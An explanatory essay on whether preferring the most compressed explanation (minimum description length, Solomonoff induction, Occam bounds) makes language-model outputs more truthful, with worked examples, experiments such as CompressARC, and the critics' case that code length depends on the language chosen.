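# Does preferring the most compressed explanation make model outputs more truthful?

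## What it means to prefer the most compressed explanation

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between explanations of data. It selects the explanation that gives the smallest total when one adds the bits needed to write down the explanation to the bits needed to write down the data with its help. The rule is an exact version of Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. It is based on the observation that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so finding regularities is much the same as compressing.

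Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text, and predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it. If the shortest description of the evidence tends to be the true one, ordinary training already pushes a model towards truth, and users could get more truthful outputs by picking those that compress best. But the same training could just as well produce tidy but false outputs if short descriptions merely tend to be tidy.

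In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald traces the idea to the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest computer program that prints it. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity within a few years. In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton turned a similar idea into a working statistical method without knowing of Kolmogorov's measure. Jorma Rissanen, who knew of Kolmogorov's work, introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978.

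### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

A description length is the number of bits it takes to state something exactly in a code fixed in advance. If the code could be chosen afterward, anything could be given a short description. For example, two friends who have read a novel could agree that the digit 1 stands for it, but this wouldn't compress the novel because their code would have to include its full text.

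The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits each. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly a print instruction followed by the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. No loop produces it, but the imbalance makes it compressible. The formula for biased sources in Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives about 7,200 bits for such a string.

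Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program for a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but no procedure can determine, for every string, whether a shorter one exists. In practice, people use weaker codes whose lengths they can calculate, including ordinary file compressors such as gzip. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

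### Probability as code length

Work on language models mostly uses another measure, from Claude Shannon's information theory. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) contrast the two in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an individual string, regardless of where the string came from, while Shannon's measure needs a probability distribution. In Shannon's measure, an outcome of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Heads on a fair coin takes 1 bit, an outcome with a one-in-eight chance takes 3, and a near certainty takes almost none.

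In a binary code where no codeword is the beginning of another, a codeword of length ℓ uses a share 2^−ℓ of the available space, so a 1-bit codeword takes half the space and a 3-bit codeword an eighth. These shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality), so once they reach 1, shortening one codeword means lengthening at least one other. Probabilities obey the same limit. Every such code therefore corresponds to a set of probabilities, and every set of probabilities to a code, up to rounding (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

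### The two-part code and a biased coin

The original form of MDL splits a description in two. For a hypothesis H and data D, the total is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. One of Grünwald's examples is a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. H is the law of falling bodies, which takes only a few coefficients. The heights remain for the second part, along with the small deviations of the measured times from the law. A wilder curve through every single point would leave no deviations, but stating that curve would usually take more bits than it saved.

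For example, a coin tossed 1,000 times might land heads 700 times. If we assume the coin is fair, each toss takes 1 bit to encode, so the whole record takes 1,000 bits. If we assume it lands heads 70% of the time, each head takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515 bits, and each tail takes log₂(1/0.3), or 1.737 bits, so the record takes about 881 bits.

But the description must also include the bias itself. A thousand tosses determine the bias only to within a percentage point or two, so only about √1000, or 32, different values are worth distinguishing, and specifying one of them takes 5 bits. This agrees, up to a constant, with the ½ log₂ n that Grünwald and Roos give for a model with one adjustable number and n observations. The total is about 886 bits, 114 fewer than with the fair coin.

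With 510 heads, the fair coin would have given the shorter total description, because the best-fitting bias would have saved about a third of a bit on the tosses but taken 5 bits to state. A hypothesis that lists all 1,000 results reduces L(D|H) to zero but raises L(H) to 1,000 bits, so memorising the results doesn't shorten the total.

The sum L(H) + L(D|H) can also be derived from Bayes' rule. A simplicity prior is a set of probabilities, chosen before seeing any data, that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In Solomonoff's version, summarised in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (Solomonoff's method averages over all programs with these weights rather than keeping only the shortest.) If we multiply such a prior by the probability that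 the hypothesis gives to the data and take minus the logarithm, we get L(H) + L(D|H). So the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable under Bayes' rule, if we accept the prior.

It is disputed whether shorter explanations are more likely to be true. Some theorems limit how often a short hypothesis that fits its data can be wrong on new data. Grünwald, however, does not read MDL as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. He defends it as a strategy for learning from limited data, so it can be judged as clever or stupid but not as true or false.

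### What language-model training minimises

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the text's probability. In base 2, this sum is the code length of the text in bits.

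Arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into an actual code. Delétang and colleagues illustrate it with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder narrows the interval to 0 to 0.45. The model gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, so the coder keeps six tenths of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole string, and the coder sends a binary number that identifies the interval. Likely strings have wide intervals, which short numbers can identify. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for an entire text.

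Delétang and colleagues conclude that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective". They also show that the resulting models can compress data other than text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, while the image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%.

All of this covers only L(D|H), but a receiver also needs the model to decode the message. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models by how well they compress new documents, leaves the model's size out of its figures. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that a strict measure would include it. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. Including the model, at two bytes per weight, raised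 the figure to 1,409%.

A different code, which statisticians call a prequential code, avoids this by never sending the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. Both then train on that batch, which gives them the same slightly better network, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch. By the end, Bob has all the data and has rebuilt the trained model. The total message length still accounts for the model, because the early batches took more bits than they would have taken under the final network.

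For the coin, a predictor that starts at even odds and updates after every toss uses about 5 bits more over the 1,000 tosses than one that starts with the right bias. Stating the bias outright also took 5 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used a prequential code, which works the same way, to compress the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 4.1 kilobits. That is about 2% of their uncompressed size, and the network was 99.5% accurate on digits it had not seen. A very large network can therefore be part of a short description.

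Developers who train a language model in a single pass over fresh text compute very nearly this code length as they go, but they don't include the length of the learning procedure. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds that length, which makes the total an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

In model compression, engineers round a trained network's weights to fewer digits, or delete some, so that the network will run on cheaper hardware. This makes the file smaller after the learning is over, and does not involve choosing between explanations of the data.

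### Patterned facts and arbitrary facts

The multiplication table up to 100 by 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 133,000 bits to write out at a fixed length per entry. A program of about forty characters, with two loops and a multiplication, can print the whole table and takes only about 330 bits. A list of 10,000 people's birthdays takes about 85,000 bits if all 365 dates are equally likely, because each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats facts like these birthdays as one random choice among the K^N ways of giving each of N questions one of K answers. Recording that choice takes N log₂ K bits, the same calculation as for the birthdays.

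A cleverer code would not bring the second figure down. There are fewer than 2^m strings shorter than m bits, so the 2^m strings of exactly m bits cannot all have shorter codewords. Grünwald and Vitányi use this count to derive a limit on every possible code: among equally likely strings of the same length, it can shorten fewer than one in 2^k by more than k bits. Fewer than one list in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than 10 of its 85,000 bits. The two descriptions also grow at different rates. Extending the table to 1,000 by 1,000 adds two characters to the program, while adding another 10,000 people to the list adds another 85,000 bits.

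An arbitrary fact is one that no pattern predicts, so a learner can only memorise it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates "arbitrary" facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calls them random facts and mentions phone numbers and biographical details.

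Ordinary text mixes structure with random facts. A model can learn the grammar and stock phrases of biographies once and reuse them for every biography, but it has to store each date of birth separately. Guo and Li argue that structured knowledge and random facts compete for a model's limited memory, and that structure takes precedence because learning it lowers the training loss more.

Whether something counts as a pattern or an arbitrary fact depends partly on the learner, because a pattern that is too hard for a given model to find is an arbitrary fact for that model. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of pseudorandom generators, which are short programs whose output no reasonably fast procedure can tell from coin tosses. The output has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, but a learner with limited computing time can compress it no better than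 real randomness.

A short text can also require a long description. A random password of 100 characters takes about 650 bits to describe, twice as many as the entire multiplication table, which would fill many pages. Similarly, a short answer from a language model can be very improbable, while a long one can be almost entirely predictable.

### Where the preference can act

During training, the data to be explained is the training text. Developers lower the loss on this text rather than comparing hypotheses one at a time, and the weights that lower it most capture regularities shared by many documents. A preference for compression at this stage affects what the model comes to represent as fact.

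Once the weights are fixed, a user can still apply the preference to single outputs by having the model produce several candidate answers and keeping the most probable one. The code length of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so the most probable candidate has the shortest code. The user could also favour the candidate with the simplest explanation, or set a limit on code length and have the model decline to answer above it, which is known as abstention. The candidate with the shortest code may still be a poor answer. Suppose a model gives one date for somebody's birthday a probability of 2%, and the next most probable date 1%. The first date has a code length of 5.6 bits and the second 6.6, but if those probabilities are accurate, the first date is wrong 49 times out of 50.

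The preference can also apply to a whole set of answers. One asks the model many questions and looks for the combination of answers with the shortest joint description. A model that has seen the other answers in this set can easily predict each one, a property called mutual predictability. The best set may include an answer that looks unlikely by itself but fits the rest, and exclude a likely one that doesn't fit.

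Choosing the likeliest answer or a mutually predictable set means scoring outputs with the model's own probabilities, so the trained model serves as the code. Any errors it picked up in training are therefore built into the code lengths. Even if compression works well in training, that would not by itself show that choosing outputs by code length makes them more truthful.

### Truth, generalization and consistency

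Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's assertions are true. Generalization is how accurately the model predicts new cases from the same source as its training data. A model can generalize well without being truthful. For example, if most writers in the source repeat a misconception, a model that predicts the next writer will repeat it too is generalizing well.

The most compressed explanation can also differ from the true one when facts are arbitrary. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) analyses an idealised world of reusable rules and arbitrary facts. In this world, a model can learn the rules accurately and do about as well on new examples as on its training examples, yet still fail to tell facts from plausible non-facts, because the arbitrary facts need separate memory. Such a model is liable to confabulate, meaning that it confidently makes specific, fluent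 and false statements. Many papers call this hallucination.

Consistency is agreement among a model's own statements, and the multiplication table shows that consistent statements can all be false. A change of two characters, or 16 bits, makes the program print every product plus one. All 10,000 entries are then wrong, but they follow a single rule, so anyone who has seen a few can predict the rest. This is a coherent falsehood, a false system that takes about as many bits to encode as the truth. A table with 100 unrelated errors needs the correct program plus a list of exceptions, which takes roughly 20 bits per error, or 2,000 bits in all. The table with 100 wrong entries therefore takes far more bits to encode than the table with 10,000.

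## The case that shorter explanations are more likely to be true

Defenders of compression argue that when a short hypothesis fits a large amount of data, luck is a poor explanation of the fit, so we can expect the hypothesis to hold up on new data. This argument depends on checking the hypothesis against data, and it does not imply that short statements in general tend to be true. For example, a multiplication table in which every product is one too high takes few bits to encode, but a single correct product is enough to refute it.

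### Solomonoff's theorem about prediction

Solomonoff's version of the argument concerns a learner who watches a sequence of bits and, after each one, assigns a probability to the next. The bits come from an unknown source, μ, which is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next bit, given the bits so far. The rule may be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π, or random, like a biased coin. The theorem requires only that μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities to any precision. This setup can also describe scientific inquiry. Vitányi and Li explain in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Solomonoff treated an investigator's whole record of experiments and outcomes as the beginning of one long binary sequence, and a theory as a program that prints such a sequence.

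Solomonoff's predictor, M, is the previous section's weighted average over all programs. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ and drops out if its output disagrees with the bits seen so far. M's probability that the next bit is 0 is roughly the share of the remaining weight on programs that print 0 next.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

Here Sₙ is the expected squared error at step n, which is the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to a 0, averaged over all the sequences that μ could have produced up to that point. The sum on the left is over infinitely many steps. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35.

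If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 347, however long the sequence gets. A typical error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to that total, so errors at least that large can occur at no more than about 34,700 steps. If the shortest program has 100 bits, the limit is about 3,470 steps.

The proof compares code lengths. One of the programs in the mixture computes μ itself and has a starting weight of about 2^−K(μ), so M gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Encoding a sequence with M therefore takes at most about K(μ) more bits than encoding it with μ. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the same kind of limit for any weighted mixture of predictors. For every possible sequence, the number of extra bits relative to any one predictor in the mixture is at most minus the logarithm of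 that predictor's starting weight. Wrong probabilities require extra bits, on average at least 2s / ln 2 for a squared error of s. Since M uses at most about K(μ) extra bits in total, its total squared error is at most about K(μ) times ln 2 / 2.

The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs, so no particular step is guaranteed to be free of it. A source that prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s has a very short program, but M will assign a high probability to another 0 at the switch. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a version for deterministic sources, in which the probability M assigns to the actual next bit falls short of 1 by less than 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t, so large errors become rare.

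Vitányi and Li also give the example of a sequence in which the digits of π alternate with random digits. After enough data, M gives a probability close to 1 to each correct digit of π and close to 1/10 to each possible digit in the random positions. A model that treated arbitrary facts this way would not confabulate, because its probabilities would reflect its uncertainty.

Averaging over programs, as M does, can give different predictions from keeping only the shortest one. In another of Vitányi and Li's examples, a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and the evidence makes one third twice as probable as two thirds. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction weighs both hypotheses and gives 4/9. However, Vitányi and Li prove that the difference almost always disappears for long sequences that are typical of their source.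 The most probable continuation is then the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats Solomonoff's theorem as the main justification for using this kind of prediction on long sequences of low complexity.

### Why few short hypotheses fit by luck

The Occam bound applies to a single hypothesis, without averaging over programs. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also a fast method of learning. They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a hypothesis that is right about most new cases.

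The simplest form of the bound starts with a code for hypotheses, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Somebody then draws N examples independently from a source and labels each one correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples has an error rate on new cases from the same source of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

where L is the length of that hypothesis in bits.

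Suppose there are 10,000 examples and we accept a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, so δ is 0.05. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits that fits them all has an error rate of at most 7.0%. For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the limit is 0.7%. For one of 10,000 bits, which is long enough to list a yes-or-no answer for every example, the limit is 69%, higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing. The accepted risk matters much less than the length. Reducing the risk from 5% to one in a million raises each limit by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

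There are fewer short hypotheses than long ones, so a short one is less likely to fit the data by luck. A worthless hypothesis that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20 examples. There are only 1,024 hypotheses of 10 bits, so even if all of them were worthless, the chance that any would fit all 20 examples is less than one in a thousand. But there are about a billion hypotheses of 30 bits, and if all of those were worthless, about a thousand would still fit. Fitting the examples is therefore good evidence for a 10-bit hypothesis but almost none for a 30-bit one.

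The general proof uses the same count. A hypothesis with error rate ε fits N independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). If ε is above the limit in the formula, this probability is below δ × 2^−L. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adds up these probabilities over hypotheses of every length. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^−L sum to at most 1, so the chance that any hypothesis with an error rate above its limit fits all N examples is at most δ.

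The same paper applies this to learners who always choose the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. The true rule also fits, so the chosen hypothesis cannot be longer than it. If the true rule takes 100 bits, the learner in the example above gets an error rate of at most 0.7% without knowing the rule or its length. This is the most direct link between brevity and accuracy in the literature. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) says that the counting theorem "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor.

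Real hypotheses usually make some mistakes on the data they were chosen to fit. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states a version of the bound for this case: the error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on the examples plus the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N). With 10,000 examples and the same 5% risk, this adds 6.0 percentage points for a hypothesis of 100 bits and 18.7 points for one of 1,000. Shorter hypotheses still get a tighter bound, but the bound is much looser than for hypotheses that fit the examples without mistakes.

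These limits all apply to error rates, so a rule that fails only in cases the source seldom produces can pass the test and still be false. The bound also leaves open whether a long hypothesis is correct. For a hypothesis of 20,000 bits, the formula gives a maximum error rate of 139%, which rules out nothing. The counting works for any code fixed in advance, however eccentric, and the objection that the argument is circular starts from this fact.

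### Identifying the true hypothesis

A stronger claim for MDL is that it eventually finds the true distribution. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved a version of this in 1991 for two-part codes. The learner has a finite or infinite list of candidate probability distributions, each with a codeword. After every observation, the learner picks the candidate with the smallest L(H) + L(D|H). If the observations are independent draws from a distribution on the list, then with probability 1 the learner eventually settles on that distribution and never leaves it, a property statisticians call consistency.

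With enough data, a true hypothesis overtakes a false one that has a shorter codeword, because the shorter codeword saves a fixed number of bits while the true hypothesis's savings on the data keep growing. Suppose the list contains a fair coin with a codeword of 1 bit and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time with a codeword of 100 bits, and the second is the true one. The fair coin starts 99 bits ahead, but the true hypothesis saves an average of 0.119 bits per toss, so it catches up after about 830 tosses and then keeps pulling away. If its codeword were 1,000 bits long, it would need about 8,400 tosses.

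Consistency therefore means that a preference for short hypotheses does no permanent harm when the true hypothesis is among those considered. It doesn't show that shorter hypotheses are more likely to be true, because a learner using a code that gave simple hypotheses long codewords would also eventually find the true one. Sterkenburg states a similar theorem for weighted mixtures, whose predictions converge to those of the true source if the mixture gives that source any weight above zero. The benefit of a simplicity prior is that the learner needs less data to find the true hypothesis if it happens to be short.

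Vitányi and Li point out that MDL will also choose a simpler, false hypothesis if a complex true one happens to produce data that look too neat, as when a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row. Such runs are improbable, so the theorem still holds with probability 1.

### Solving puzzles by compression alone

The theorems do not show that anyone can find short hypotheses in practice. Liao and Gu (2025) tested whether this is possible in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, using ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving every object one square to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right.

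The CompressARC system trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts from a randomly initialised network with 76,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and looks for a short program that outputs the whole puzzle. The program must reproduce all the known grids exactly, but it may put anything in the answer grid. If the shortest program captures the puzzle's rule, it should fill in the answer grid correctly.

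Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fixed the outline of the program and left blanks in it. The program generates random numbers, passes them through the network to predict every square, and then corrects the network's errors in the known grids. Two numbers, called seeds, determine the random input and the corrections, and training shortens them together. A network that has captured the rule needs few corrections, and an input that carries little information needs only a short seed. Liao and Gu count only the seeds, on the grounds that they take up most of the program, so the quantity they minimise approximates the program's length but leaves out the space taken up by the weights.

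After 2,000 training steps (about 20 minutes) per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network trained on the same single puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. Systems with more data did better. A model trained on both the training and the test puzzles reached 40.3%, and OpenAI's o3, trained on text from the internet, reached 87.5% on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark. CompressARC won a third-place paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

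In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre, such as red for up and blue for down. After 50 training steps the network drew the lines in the right places, and after 200 it filled the spaces between them with blobs of colour. By step 350 it had the right colours for the side boxes, but the colour of the middle one was still uncertain. When training ended, 14 of the 18 parts of the input carried no information. The other four held what the program needed, including the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. In some repeat runs, the pressure to shorten the description also reduced one of those four to zero, and without that part of the rule the network usually failed to find the right answer.

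The result is good evidence that a search for short descriptions can recover a hidden rule from a few examples, though how much compression contributed is less clear. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand for these puzzles, using the training set as a guide. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike and has special operations for extending shapes across a grid. These choices shorten the description of the right sort of rule. The standard image network had none of them, so the gap between 20% and 0.75% reflects the design as well as the objective.

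### Keeping an exact rule in a small network

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares MDL with the usual methods for preventing overfitting, which is when a model fits accidents of its training data. These methods, called regularisation, add a penalty to the loss. The L1 penalty is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Neither measures how many bits the weights take to write down. A weight of 0.02234 gets a smaller penalty than a weight of 0.1, but it takes more bits to write as a fraction, because it is 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in the digits of one small weight.

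The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In one language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others use matched brackets, nested additions, or sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the team took a network whose probabilities matched those of the true grammar and put a copy into a population of random networks. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to networks and keeps those that score better. One run used the MDL score, which penalizes the length of the network's full description. Others used L1, L2, or no penalty except a size cap of three times the correct network's description length.

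The table shows how far the loss of the winning network on test strings was above the lowest achievable, in percent.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, then as many b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
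| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The negative figure is possible because the test set is only a finite sample of the language. The networks that did badly had overfitted the training strings. On matched parentheses and brackets, the L2 network's loss was 5.9% below the true grammar's on the training set but 21.3% above it on the test set. The correct networks were available from the beginning, but other networks did better on the ordinary scores.

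MDL did not always keep the correct network. For parentheses and brackets, it replaced a correct network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that was not exactly correct. The shorter network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so the total description length fell by about 243 bits. For the fragment of English, the winning network assigned zero probability to at least one continuation that the grammar allows. In both cases, the search found a network with a shorter total description than the correct one, given the amount of data it had.

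When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, all four scores stayed within 1.3% of the optimum on the three easiest languages, and MDL's advantage appeared mainly on the harder ones. They could not test MDL with gradient descent, which developers use to train language models, because gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the MDL score around a correct network and finds it highly irregular. Every search began with a correct network in the population, so the experiments show that MDL is good at keeping a correct rule but provide little evidence about whether it would help a network find one.

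### The simplicity bias of ordinary networks

Ordinary neural networks seem to favour simple rules even without a penalty for length. This would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can generalise, even though they could fit those examples in countless ways that fail on new ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions among those that take seven bits and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions. The team set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a method related to file compression. The probability of getting a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. Because the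 number of functions doubles with each extra bit, the network was about equally likely to produce a function at every level of complexity, whereas picking functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

The team also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them without bias did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the far greater number of complex functions. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

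In another test, the team discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner had its lowest error rate when this cap equalled the target's complexity. As the team raised the cap further, the error rate rose linearly, just as the Occam bound grows linearly with L. The strongly biased network's error rate hardly changed, because it seldom chose the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

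Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs made more errors when the bias was weaker. The advantage of the strong bias shrank when the team made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with wrong ones. These tests are less direct, because nobody can list all the functions involved and the team had to use another measure of complexity. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) likewise predicts that the bias will improve generalization on structured data and probably worsen it on data closer to random.

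Researchers disagree about how close ordinary training comes to minimising description length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. That is hard to reconcile with the poor results of L1 and L2 regularisation in the experiments of Abudy and colleagues. The results may differ because the theory concerns the smallest-weight network that can perform the task, while the experiments measured the networks that particular searches found.

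There is also no proof that the bias leads to good generalization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the proofs in the classical theory rely on the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas recent explanations of neural networks appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. For now, the claim rests on experiments, mostly with small networks. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

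### What each result assumes

Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable source. Sterkenburg notes that treating this as no restriction means assuming that nature itself is computable, which is hard to assess. The source must also be short compared with the amount of data, because for a source of a billion bits, the bound allows a total squared error of 347 million. Finally, the theorem is about M, which no program can compute. Sterkenburg summarizes an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, another program can calculate the predictor's probabilities for each next bit and then print a bit that was given a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every language model is a computable predictor, so none can have Solomonoff's guarantee for all computable sources.

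The Occam bound requires independent examples from the same source as the future cases, correct labels, and a code fixed before anyone sees the data. It does not assume that the world is simple or computable, but it is useful only if some short hypothesis fits the data. For the list of 10,000 birthdays in the previous section, almost certainly no hypothesis much shorter than 85,000 bits fits, so the formula gives a maximum error rate of 589%.

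The guarantee in Barron and Cover's theorem holds only when there are enough independent observations and the true hypothesis is among the candidates. The experiments met a condition similar to the second by design, because a definite rule generated the puzzles and the strings. They also relied on a search that could find a short description. Liao and Gu made this possible with a specialised network, and Abudy and colleagues did so by supplying the answer at the start.

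Applying these results to truthfulness requires one more premise, that the data are accurate. The Occam bound assumes correct labels, and the other two theorems describe whatever source produced the data. For a language model, that source is what people write, so the theorems support beliefs about the world only to the extent that the writing is accurate.

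## The case that simplicity is no evidence of truth in itself

Critics of Occam's razor mostly accept the theorems behind it. They argue that the theorems' conclusions come entirely from their assumptions, and that being short doesn't in itself make a hypothesis more credible. They object that length depends on the language used to measure it, that the argument for the razor assumes its own conclusion, that no preference succeeds on every problem, and that simplicity may be useful for reasons other than truth. A more serious difficulty is that when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true, a learner who follows MDL can keep choosing bad ones forever, even if a much better one is among them.

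### Length depends on the language

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits at least two rules. If each number is double the one before, the next is 32. But the numbers are also the most regions you can make in a circle by joining 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on its edge with straight lines, and by that rule the next number is 31. Suppose that a program for doubling takes 40 bits in some programming language and a program for the circle rule takes 200. If we add a built-in command that counts the regions, the circle program might shrink to 24 bits while the doubling program stays at 40. If we choose between the rules by program length alone, we get doubling in the original language and the circle rule in the extended one.

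The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

for every string x, where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the Kolmogorov complexities of x in the two languages. To prove it, one writes an interpreter in A, which is a program that runs programs written in B. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is an A program for x, so K_A(x) is larger than K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. In the example, someone with the original language can run any program from the extended one by first defining the missing command, which takes about 200 bits. So c is about 200, which is enough to reverse a ranking that rests on a difference of 160.

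Sterkenburg explains that the theorem guarantees only that a sequence's complexity per symbol becomes the same in any two fixed languages as the sequence grows. For any given sequence, we can still choose two languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

More data usually decides between competing rules. The sixth number in the sequence, 31 or 32, eliminates one of them. Noisy data takes longer: with the previous section's fair and biased coins, overcoming a head start of 200 bits would take about 1,700 tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, which defends Solomonoff's method, concedes that other methods may do better on short sequences. It proposes taking earlier or common knowledge into account.

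One could also restrict the choice to natural languages, since nobody would design one with a special command for circles. Sterkenburg answers that this restriction needs a separate argument, because Solomonoff's theory justifies all universal languages equally. He thinks the argument would look much like a case for one particular bias. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the reply about more data may not be available in practice, because real learners can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions.

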